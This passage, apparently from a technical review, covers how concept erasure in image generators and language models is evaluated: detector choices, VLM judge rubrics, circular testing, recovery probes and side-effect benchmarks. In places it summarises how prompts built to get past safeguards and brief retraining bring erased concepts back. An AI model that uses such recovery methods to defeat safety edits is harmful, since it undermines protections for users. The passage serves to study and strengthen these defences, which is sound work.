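Anyone who tests an edited model has to choose the prompts, and also an instrument that decides whether each output shows the concept. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, a paper on editing text encoders, write the result of such a test as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}}(M') = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\phi_c(M'(p))\big]$$

Here $M'$ is the edited model, $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\phi_c$ is 1 if the output shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the share of outputs that show the concept. Farashah and colleagues prove an upper limit on this share, but the proof takes $\phi_c$ as given and would hold even if $\phi_c$ detected something else. In a test, the concept is whatever $\phi_c$ detects, even if the developer used another definition for the edit.

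### Detectors and similarity scores

Many papers on erasing nudity test their results with NudeNet, which detects body parts and has no label for nudity itself. Its documentation lists 18 labels: nine exposed body parts, seven covered ones, and a male and a female face. NudeNet gives a location and a score for each part it finds, and the tester decides which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be.

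These choices vary between papers. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts all nine exposed parts at a threshold of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four labels (anus, female breasts, female genitalia and male genitalia) at 0.7. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also uses four, but with the male chest instead of the anus.

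Q16, the classifier trained on American moral ratings, compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a learned prompt for each of its two classes and picks the closer class. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes a similar design for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which blocks a picture if its embedding is too close to any of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". Because Q16 classifies inappropriateness in general, it can't show which kind of content an edit removed. If a developer erases violence and Q16 then flags a smaller share of pictures, the drop could come from fewer riots, less blood or fewer obscene gestures.

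For objects and styles, testers often measure the CLIP similarity between the picture and the concept's name. This score has no natural threshold below which the concept counts as absent, and it can disagree with a classifier. When Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods, pictures made after gradient ascent had the highest similarity to the erased concepts, yet a classifier recognised those concepts in only 0.6% of them, the second-lowest share.

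Classifiers need a cut-off too. Xiang and colleagues count a picture as a Van Gogh only if Van Gogh is the classifier's top prediction, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts it if Van Gogh is among the top ten.

### Written rubrics for a model that judges pictures

Kil and colleagues wrote eight rubrics for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to use in grading pictures. The rubrics cover nudity, violence, harassment, hate, self-harm, illegal activity, and shocking and disturbing content. The model grades each picture "not relevant", "safe", "partial" or "full". "Not relevant" means that the picture contains nothing to do with the subject, which for nudity means no person. The main score, the safety rate, is the share of pictures graded safe or partial, so a partial violation counts as a success.

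The rules for doubtful cases are inconsistent. For nudity, the judge must choose the less severe grade when in doubt, but for violence, a weapon, a person and "aggressive framing" are enough for the most severe grade. The rubrics also overlap. A zombie walking alone is only a partial case of disturbing content, but a pale, corpse-like figure is a full violation under the rubric for shocking content.

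Suppose an edited model produces the six pictures below, and NudeNet gives the scores in the second column. The next two columns apply the label sets and thresholds from *Beyond Text Prompts* and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure*, and the last applies the nudity rubric:

| Picture | NudeNet finds | Nine labels, 0.6 | Four labels, 0.7 | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in swimming trunks | Male chest, 0.85 | Nudity | No nudity | Partial |
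| Barefoot woman in a long dress | Feet, 0.75 | Nudity | No nudity | Safe |
| Woman in a bikini | Belly, 0.80 | Nudity | No nudity | Partial |
| Topless woman in jeans | Female breasts, 0.90 | Nudity | Nudity | Partial |
| Detailed painting of a naked woman | Female breasts, 0.65 | Nudity | No nudity | Full |
| Grey noise | Nothing | No nudity | No nudity | Not relevant |

With nine labels, the tester reports nudity in five of the six pictures. With four labels, the tester reports it in only one, and counting only full violations of the rubric gives a different one. The topless woman is a doubtful case because the rubric lists "topless but wearing bottoms" as partial and "fully exposed breasts" as full. The rule for doubtful cases favours "partial".

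The disagreement is just as large with real pictures. Kil and colleagues graded the same images with both their judge and NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.8. On 142 prompts likely to produce nudity, Unified Concept Editing lowered the NudeNet rate by about a third, from 64.8% to 43.0%, and the judge's rate of full violations by about half, from 33.1% to 16.2%.

The "not relevant" grade can change the result even more. On a set of 79 prompts designed to bypass safeguards, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the pictures from RECE, the successor to Unified Concept Editing, and the judge found no full violations. But 45.6% of the pictures contained no person and so didn't count as safe. This left a safety rate of only 54.4%, compared with 45.6% for the unedited model. Leaving out the person is a failure if the replacement concept was a clothed person, but not if it was an empty prompt, which doesn't specify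 a person.

For self-harm, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion ranked best or worst in the comparison, depending on the measure. It had the lowest Q16 rate, at 13.3%, meaning the fewest images were flagged as inappropriate, but it also had the lowest safety rate, at 5.0%.

### How well the instruments agree with people

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with the consensus of two human annotators on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the consensus on 59.0% of the images, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%. Guessing randomly between safe and unsafe would match it about half the time. Stable Diffusion's filter probably scored low because it is designed to detect explicit images, while the annotators judged safety in general.

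Studies seem to disagree about which errors are common in nudity detectors. *Localized Concept Erasure* warns of false positives, and Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. But *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that its detector's errors were mostly misses. In a manual check of 1,800 decisions about body parts for each source of images, the detector missed a body part in 12% of decisions for generated pictures and 25% for pictures from LAION, a web collection. It gave false positives in less than 1%.

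The choice of pictures may explain the difference. The manual check used easily recognisable nudity, while the complaints about false alarms concern swimwear, blurs and other borderline cases. Edited models tend to produce such images, so a detector's accuracy on clear photographs is weak evidence of how well it will perform on their output.

The vision-language judge has its own bias toward grading images as full violations. Across all eight rubrics, its exact grades matched the human majority verdict for 62.2% of Kil and colleagues' 328 images, or 82.6% after merging "safe" with "partial". It graded 85 images as full violations, including 32 of the 34 that people graded that way, so its rate of full violations would be 26%, compared with 10% from the human grades.

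In another check, the judge had to choose the safer of two pictures. It called more than half of the pairs a tie and chose correctly in 41.8% of all pairs. When it chose one, it was right 94.7% of the time.

### When the same program defines and grades the concept

A detector's mistakes do more harm if the developer also used the detector to make the edit. In the earlier example, the forget set contained only bloodshed, so the model passed a test with a blood detector but still produced pictures of riots. The same problem arises when a developer uses one classifier both to choose the training examples and to test the result, because the classifier misses the same kinds of examples both times.

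Some published results may contain a circle of this kind. SGF, a method that guides the model while it runs, uses NudeNet as part of its procedure. Kil and colleagues tested it in combination with another method, SAFREE, on four sets of prompts, and compared the results with their own method:

| Prompt set | SGF, NudeNet | SGF, judge | Kil and colleagues, NudeNet | Kil and colleagues, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
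| UnlearnDiff | 1.4% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 1.3% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 12.5% | 18.6% | 42.5% | 15.4% |
| P4DN | 6.0% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 2.6% |

The NudeNet columns show the share of pictures flagged, and the judge columns show full violations. SGF does better than the other method on every set according to NudeNet, but worse on every set according to the judge. But using NudeNet inside a method doesn't guarantee a good NudeNet score. When Kil and colleagues combined SAFREE with Safe Denoiser, a second method that uses NudeNet, the combination scored worse than SAFREE alone on all four sets. On MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet flagged 50.3% of the combination's pictures and 32.4% of SAFREE's.

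The judge isn't neutral either, since Kil and colleagues wrote its rubrics and developed the method it scored highest. They also tuned that method separately for each I2P category, which raised its average safety rate from 66.0% to 73.6%. If they used the judge's grades to choose those settings, the higher figure partly measures how well the method fits the judge. They also used a classifier to select their I2P prompts, taking the 60 with the highest Q16 scores in each category. Harms that Q16 misses will therefore be rare in the sample, however the images are graded.

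Embedding models can create the same problem. Cai and colleagues derive their prototypes of violence from CLIP embeddings and measure success with Q16, which also relies on CLIP. If CLIP places armed threats close to harmless scenes, erasure based on the prototypes may leave those threats in the generated images, and Q16 may fail to detect them. The reported improvement may still be real, but testing with a judge that doesn't use CLIP would give stronger evidence.

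Xiang and colleagues avoided circular testing in one experiment but not in another. For nudity, they used NudeNet to decide where to paint clothing in the training pictures and a different program to grade the results. For Taylor Swift, they used the same celebrity detector to locate the face to replace and to check whether the edited model could still produce her.

### Two accounts of what an edit does

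Even a perfect detector can only identify what the model produced during the test. An unedited image generator given a random string of letters still makes a coherent picture, so a coherent picture without a dog is poor evidence that an edited model can no longer make dogs. Lu and colleagues give two accounts of erasure that involve different mechanisms, one in which the model avoids the concept and one in which it has lost the ability to make it.

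When a model is edited to erase dogs, guidance-based avoidance disrupts how the prompt steers the picture, while destruction-based removal makes pictures of dogs unlikely whatever the input. After destruction-based removal, the prompt may still steer towards a dog, but the model produces something similar that it can still make.

Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe to tell these apart:

- The first searches for unusual inputs that might bring the concept back.
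- The second supplies visual context, such as a picture with a missing region or one that the original model has begun.
- The third adds noise during generation, so that the model explores pictures it would normally pass by.
- The fourth follows what appears in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, and report generating more than 100,000 images. With ordinary prompts, every method looked successful, since a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures. The probes recovered some of the erased concepts, and a method that withstood one kind of probe could fail another. ESD and Unified Concept Editing mostly behaved as the first account predicts.

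Gradient ascent and task vectors fitted the second account better. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Both methods often produced a consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD's substitutes varied. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so consistency isn't decisive evidence for the second account.

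Gradient ascent removed the concept thoroughly but left the model worse at generating unrelated ones. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 75% after Unified Concept Editing. A developer might accept that loss to remove a dangerous concept, but not to remove a cartoon character.

The probes also rely on other models to judge the pictures. In the missing-region test, the testers ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the part of the concept they had left visible, so it recognised the concept more than 60% of the time for every method. The similarity score for the filled-in region is more informative. In the noise probe, the testers kept the picture that CLIP scored as most similar to the concept.

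It would be hard even to decide which part of an image to mask when testing whether a model has lost the concept of violence. If a tester masks the gun in a picture of a robbery and the model paints a telephone, the concept may be gone, or a telephone may simply have been the more likely way to fill the gap.

### Looking for a concept inside a language model

Behavioural tests of language models have a similar weakness, as the recovery of knowledge after PISCES and retraining showed. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, therefore built a benchmark, ConceptVectors, that also checks whether an edit has changed the weights associated with a concept. It covers two models, LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B. Each has 352,256 candidate weight rows, or vectors, in its MLP layers. Hong and colleagues narrowed them down in four steps:

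1. They projected each vector onto the vocabulary, which shows the words it makes more likely, and used the average score to discard 30% of the vectors in every layer.
2. GPT-4 read the top 200 tokens for each remaining vector and rated how clearly they belonged to one specialised topic. The researchers kept vectors that scored above 0.85 out of 1.
3. They reviewed these by hand and selected vectors with a clear pattern for a concrete, specific concept. One vector's top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".
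4. They added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model ten questions about its concept, along with questions about five others. A vector passed if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the rest.

The first three steps produced 375 vectors. The fourth removed about a quarter and left 285, of which 105 were in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo.

Hong and colleagues then applied common unlearning methods and compared each vector's top tokens before and after the edit. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 200 share 198 tokens, the similarity is 198/202, or 0.98. To measure behaviour, they used BLEU, which compares the wording of an answer with the unedited model's answer and gives 1 for a perfect match. These are some of the results for LLaMA:

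| Method | Similarity of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise in the concept's vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference makes text about the concept less likely while trying to preserve the model's other predictions, and DPO trains the model to prefer text about something else. Both methods greatly changed the model's answers but barely changed the vectors. Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress the knowledge without erasing it. In a separate test on ten concepts, both methods made the vectors less active, but most prompts designed to bypass the unlearning made them more active again.

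The behavioural scores need some caution because a correct answer in new words gets a low BLEU score, and answers about other concepts changed almost as much as those about the erased one. The last row is also circular, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an oracle, because adding noise to a vector and then inspecting the same vector is bound to show a large change. Still, damaging that one vector left much of the wording intact, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues therefore treat a changed vector as necessary but not sufficient for erasure.

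The selection also favours concepts that are easy to define. Hong and colleagues kept a concept only if GPT-4 defined it clearly and consistently, and its definition matched the human annotators'. Their published examples include Netflix, Amazon Alexa and the Olympic Games. They told GPT-4 to look for a specialised topic and exclude common-sense knowledge, so a vector for violence might exist and still get a low score.

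A failed search is weak evidence that an abstract concept is gone. Knowledge of violence, for example, may be spread over many vectors, or separate vectors may represent robbery, strangling and riots. A tester could check each of these parts, but even if all of them had changed, the list might be incomplete.

### Networks small enough to read

Nobody can examine every weight that contributes to a concept in a large model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two-layer networks, whose weights a person can read. Each network learned to recognise whether its inputs satisfied any of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and each clause stood in for a concept.

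They tuned three erasure methods so that a network no longer recognised the erased clause but still recognised the others. They then retrained it and recorded how long it took to recognise the clause again in 80% of cases. A distance of 0 means that the weights encoding the clause still point in the same direction as before, and 1 means that they are perpendicular to it:

| Method | Distance from original weights | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
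|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 rounds | 37 rounds, 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 rounds | 14 rounds, 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 rounds | No recovery in 60 rounds |

After gradient ascent or a task vector edit, the clause was still plainly visible in the weights, and it could return even when the retraining data contained no examples of it. Kodama and colleagues found that retraining moved the weights almost exactly along the line of the original erasure, rather than undoing the shallow edit through small random changes. For a clause with four inputs, a random movement would have only about 0.4 of its length along that line on average, but the measured fractions were mostly above 0.9.

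Distillation was the exception. It trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data without the erased clause, so the new network never learns that clause. This is close to retraining a model without the unwanted material, which someone must first identify. Identifying it is easy here because a clause has no borderline cases. The experiment shows that knowledge can survive an apparently successful edit even when everyone agrees exactly what the concept is, though it is still unknown whether large models behave the same way.

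### A test plan

Take the developer who has edited an image generator or a language model to remove everything that meets the attack definition of violence. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the written definition but change the machinery. If CLIP embeddings or a particular classifier helped to make the edit, grade the outputs with people or with a judge that uses neither. Choose the judge's questions and thresholds before seeing any results.
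2. Have several people label a sample of the edited model's own outputs, and compare the judge with them. Precision is the share of the judge's violations that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's violations that the judge finds. They give a corrected estimate:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the judge in Kil and colleagues' human study, this is 25.9% × 0.376/0.941, or about 10.4%. Precision usually falls as violations become rarer, so figures measured on the unedited model can't be reused for the edited one.

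3. Report doubtful and irrelevant outputs separately. Suppose that, of 200 pictures, 6 clearly show an attack, 14 are doubtful, 150 are clearly harmless and 30 have nothing to do with the prompt. The developer should report a rate of 3% to 10%, with 15% irrelevant, and describe what made the 14 doubtful. Consent will probably account for many of them.
4. Test behaviour with ordinary prompts, prompts that never name violence, and the subtypes held back from training, such as the headlock. For an image model, add at least one probe that searches for inputs and one that supplies visual context. If no violation appears in $n$ independent trials, the true rate for that kind of trial could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so 100 clean pictures leave room for a rate of 3%.
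5. For a language model, look for vectors or features that match each part of the definition, and do so before the edit. Afterwards, check whether they have changed and whether brief retraining on related text restores the behaviour. If the first search finds no clear match, record that the internal check was impossible, because a search that never worked will look the same after the edit as a successful erasure.

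## How unclear boundaries show up in the results

If an edit draws a concept's boundary too narrowly, some forms of the concept remain, so a model edited to remove violence may still generate a headlock. If the boundary is too wide, the edit also removes neighbouring concepts, such as an archer at a practice range. Several benchmarks for image generators now measure both errors, mostly with everyday objects, where people largely agree on what belongs to the concept.

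### Erasing "vehicle" but not bicycles

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, which arranges prompts in a hierarchy. The top level has 11 categories, such as "vehicle" and "food". The next has 79 kinds of object from MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and the lowest has descriptions of those objects, such as "small red wooden car". A description can include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of these. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

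The researchers applied six methods to Stable Diffusion: ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM (which adds a small adapter to the model) and AdvUnlearn (which trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back). They erased a parent category, asked for its members, and used CLIP to decide which parent category each picture belonged to. These are seven of the 11 results:

| Erased category | Members recognised before | Members recognised after, across six methods |
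|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

Saha and colleagues report that, for eight erased categories, members still appeared in 80% to 100% of pictures with every method. Their table supports only seven, because electronic devices fell slightly below 80% with three methods. Either way, most of the edits did very little. All the methods suppressed "food" but still produced a large pizza on request, and all produced bicycles after erasing "vehicle".

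An unclear definition is probably much of the problem with "vehicle". UCE, for example, works from the embedding of that one word, so the edit affects bicycles only as far as their embedding resembles it. A developer who meant motor vehicles would want bicycles to stay. Some of the other categories are strange things to erase. In MS-COCO, "outdoor" covers traffic lights, fire hydrants and benches, which few people would have in mind if they asked to remove "outdoor".

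A better definition would not have fixed everything. After "bird" was erased, the edited models still produced a red bird, which is a bird under any definition. Saha and colleagues also tried erasing "couch" through all 63 of its more detailed descriptions, either all at once or one after another. Couches still appeared when the descriptions were erased all at once. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. The list was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the descriptions were erased.

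### Losing the neighbours

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, which mainly tests for the opposite error. Its more than 100 concepts fall into four groups. One contains objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers, and another contains painters with similar styles. A third, called "subset-superset", includes goldfish, guppies and koi, though none of these is a subset of another. The last contains things that people often name in pairs, such as the sun and moon.

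Amara and colleagues tested five methods and used CLIP to check three things: whether the erased concept still appeared, whether it appeared when the prompt used a paraphrase, and whether the model could still produce similar concepts. The results for objects that look alike were as follows:

| Method | Erased concept | Paraphrases | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
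| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE barely affected similar concepts but left much of the erased concept in place. ESD and Receler (which trains a small add-on against adversarial prompts) damaged similar concepts to the same extent, but paraphrased prompts produced the erased concept two and a half times as often after ESD. So damage to similar concepts and incomplete erasure don't simply trade off against each other, and one edit can cause both. Receler did far worse in the goldfish group, where accuracy on similar concepts fell from 92.1% to 36.7%.

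Saha and colleagues found the same kind of damage with compound descriptions. After erasing "blue couch", none of the methods could still produce a blue chair. The target was a specific combination, but the edits also affected things that shared only its colour and general purpose.

Erasing a concept can damage even unrelated concepts that look similar. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased Pikachu, which is yellow, and then asked for bananas. The unedited model produced a banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with four after erasure with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Some of the MACE bananas were the wrong colour. Ten pictures is a small sample, but pictures of lemons also got worse.

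The same method can also erase too little for one kind of concept and too much for another. George, Murata and colleagues (2026) found in *TILDE* that MACE removed objects such as apples and cats in only 44% of cases, while keeping 79% of related concepts. With artistic styles, it removed the style every time but kept only 3% of related concepts and 1% of unrelated ones, so the model was effectively broken.

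TILDE has an explicit boundary, so the boundary's effect can be tested. The method uses CLIP to measure how closely a generated picture matches short descriptions of the erased concept, and penalises the picture only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.22, the edit removed Pikachu in 99% of cases and kept 76% of related concepts. Without a threshold, even slight similarity was penalised, and the edit removed Pikachu every time but kept only 8% of related concepts.

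### What happens to the rest of the prompt

Prompts usually describe more than the erased concept, and an edit can spoil the rest of the picture too. Saha and colleagues tested prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and also named a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After "bench" was erased, the picture showed a wooden bird. The attribute ended up on the second object in 35% of pictures before the edits and in 52% to 61% after them. The edits acted on the noun but left its adjective active, and the model applied the adjective to the remaining object.

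In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) measured how well a model follows the rest of the prompt after a concept is erased. In their evaluation, EraseEval, the original and edited models receive the same prompt, GPT-4o captions each picture, and the score is the similarity of the two captions. If the erased concept is still visible, the score is zero. Across 11 methods, the average for objects ranged from 0.49 for ESD to 0.96 for Receler. Many methods scored very poorly on cats, dogs or frogs but not on gas pumps or golf balls. Because a visible concept scores zero, a low score could mean either that the model ignored the rest of the prompt or that the cat was still there.

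Moon and colleagues measured separately whether the concept was erased and whether the rest of the prompt still appeared. For a prompt about Sonic wearing sunglasses on a rock beside a lake, a vision-language model checked for the sunglasses, rock and lake, but not Sonic. The unedited model included 56% of such details on average, Concept Ablation 60% and Receler 50%. Concept Ablation may have done better than the unedited model because it had one fewer thing to fit into the picture. But it left the erased concept in 30% of pictures, compared with 9% for Receler.

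For nudity, the nearest harmless prompt is often the same prompt without the nudity. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) changed prompts such as "a naked man" to "a man" and scored how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The unedited model scored 0.273, and the model edited with UCE scored 0.268. Another method, SalUn, removed nudity from every test picture but scored 0.070 on the harmless prompts. The model it edited often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, which pass any test for nudity because they contain none.

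### Two edits with the same average

Researchers often combine such measurements into one number, which can hide both errors. Take two imaginary edits that are meant to remove violence under the attack definition. The tester generates 50 pictures for each of four subjects, and the invented counts below show how many turned out as they should:

| Subject | Correct result | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
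| Aimed guns | Attack gone | 50 | 50 |
| Headlocks | Attack gone | 10 | 46 |
| Archers at a range | Still there | 48 | 20 |
| Boxing matches | Still there | 48 | 40 |
| Average | | 78% | 78% |

Edit A is too narrow because it misses most headlocks, while Edit B is too wide because it has removed most of the archers. A developer who sees only the average might respond to both by making the edit stronger. That could remove more of the headlocks in A, but it would probably also remove the remaining archers in B.

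Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average doesn't solve the problem. The geometric mean, which Fuchi and Takagi use, falls sharply if any score is low. This helps catch methods such as SDD, whose four scores for objects were 0.94, 0.56, 0.37 and 0, giving an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0. In the invented example, though, attacks under A disappear in 60% of cases and neighbours survive in 96%. These figures are reversed under B, so the geometric mean is 76% for both.

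On painters' styles, UCE and MACE had similar EraseBench scores, which are harmonic means: 60.0 for UCE and 61.7 for MACE. Both left the erased painter in about a fifth of pictures. But paraphrases still produced the style 52% of the time after UCE, compared with 37% after MACE, while accuracy on similar painters was 61% after UCE and 49% after MACE. Someone protecting one painter's copyright might therefore prefer MACE, while someone running a service for art students might prefer UCE.

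General measures of picture quality can miss the damage. When Komaei Koma and colleagues used MACE to remove nudity, FID, one such measure, rose only from 17.9 to 18.8, but the model's score for placing objects correctly relative to one another fell by more than half, and its score for colours fell by a quarter. A perfect erasure score is even less useful for detecting damage. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports that SAeUron, a method based on sparse autoencoders, erased its target concepts in 100% of cases, while the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 25.8 to 14.1.

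### From symptom to remedy

The pattern of errors can suggest what is wrong with a definition. The symptoms in this table come from the experiments, but most of the diagnoses and remedies are inferences:

| Symptom | Likely fault in the definition | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| "Vehicle" is gone but bicycles remain | It names a category without its members | List the subtypes, and hold some back for testing |
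| "Bird" is gone but a red bird remains | It covers a phrase instead of what the picture shows | Add varied descriptions and example pictures |
| A similar thing disappears, such as a tiger after "cat" | It names no neighbours to keep | List the siblings, then test the erased concept again |
| Bananas disappear after "Pikachu" | The examples make colour or shape part of the concept | Use pairs of examples that differ only in the concept |
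| The bench is gone but the bird is wooden | Nothing takes the erased object's place | Choose a replacement that can carry the attribute, such as a stool |
| The person disappears along with the nudity | The replacement is empty or too distant | Choose one that keeps the person and setting |
| The method finds absurd neighbours | The name has several meanings | State which meaning is intended |
| Much of the concept remains and many neighbours disappear | One label covers several concepts | Split it, and define and test each part |

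The developer can check whether the definition is at fault by adding the missing item to the method's input and repeating the edit. If the model still generates bicycles when the list includes "bicycle", the method needs changing. Developers can use hierarchies like the one from Tu and colleagues to help fill in subtypes, and the procedure from Zhang and colleagues to find candidate siblings.

Listing neighbours to retain sometimes weakens the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain set, the neighbours partly recovered, but cats gradually came back too. The two-dimensional example of UCE had the same difficulty. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu, however, adding prompts for related concepts raised the share that survived from 76% to 84%, and the erasure stayed at 99%. Their threshold may explain this, since neighbours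 below it receive no direct penalty, but they tested only one character.

Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases seems safer than erasing the concept alone. In EraseBench, erasing the paraphrases too gave a score of 78.3 for freedom from visual distortions, compared with 71.9 for the concept alone and 71.4 for the concept together with unrelated concepts.

Multiple meanings are the easiest problem to fix. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that automatically finds a concept's neighbours. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned the television personality Chumlee and the fictional singer Lily Chou-Chou, and the erasure failed. When the researchers wrote "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead, it returned Pomeranians, corgis and other dogs.

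### Whether the results carry over to abstract concepts

Saha and colleagues restricted their benchmark to objects and visible attributes so that programs could recognise them. EraseBench includes some explicit and culturally sensitive concepts, but its main results for them are harmonic means, which don't separate the two errors.

The most direct comparison comes from Moon and colleagues, who tested seven methods on celebrities, cartoon characters, painters' styles, and a group made up of "nudity", "violent" and "disturbing". They used about 10,000 prompts for each concept. They also asked for the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP's embeddings, to see which neighbours survived. The table shows two of the methods:

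| Erased concepts | Concept present: unedited | ESD | Receler | Neighbours present: unedited | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 48.2% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| Characters | 68.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 57.8% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Styles | 63.8% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 69.8% | 38.4% | 33.7% |
| Nudity, violent, disturbing | 64.7% | 34.3% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 12.4% | 32.7% |

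Receler's 27.2% was the best result any method achieved for the last group. ESD left more than a third of the pictures inappropriate, yet it damaged neighbouring concepts more than in any other group. Its edited model could no longer produce a baby, a doll or a machine. Incomplete erasure and damage to neighbouring concepts therefore both seem to get worse when the concept is broad and abstract.

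Part of the difference may come from how the experiment was set up. Moon and colleagues erased the three sensitive concepts together in one model, but erased each celebrity, character and style separately. They also judged the sensitive pictures with Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general. UCE's results suggest that the choice of concept matters a great deal. UCE left 60.3% of the sensitive pictures inappropriate, but when Komaei Koma and colleagues used it on nudity alone, it succeeded on 93.5% of the test prompts. The two studies used different prompts and detectors, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the concept matters.

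Test results are also harder to interpret for abstract concepts. A red car is always a car, so if one appears after "car" has been erased, the edit was too narrow. If a boxer with a cut eyebrow appears after "violence" has been erased, the edit failed under the injury definition but succeeded under the attack definition. Moon and colleagues had a language model list what violent content involves, and the list included "war", "damage" and "hostility". One of the resulting prompts describes civilians fleeing a burning city under bombardment. An edit that followed the attack definition exactly could leave that scene alone, because the scene doesn't have to show anyone aiming a weapon at a visible target, but the benchmark would count the edit as a failure.

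Checking whether the rest of the prompt is preserved is similarly difficult. Moon and colleagues left the sensitive concepts out of that test because they tend to affect the whole prompt. If a robbery becomes a purchase, the gun, the mask and the cashier's fear should all change, so a low similarity between the captions may be the right result. George and colleagues warn that CLIP similarity may be too weak a measure for ambiguous concepts, which would make their threshold unreliable.

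*ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well image generators depict abstract concepts, offers a possible way to build better tests of edits. Seven linguistics students revised its questions to remove anything a viewer couldn't judge from the picture. For loyalty, the questions ask whether the picture shows an ongoing relationship and sustained support, so two people merely standing together don't qualify. A tester could use questions like these to find neighbours of an abstract concept, by collecting pictures that satisfy all but one of them, and then check that the edited model can still generate such pictures.

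Such tests are not yet part of the standard tools. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for comparing 12 erasure methods on nine measures, including how well they retain other concepts. Its public leaderboard covers only nudity, and the researchers leave concepts beyond nudity and violence to future work.
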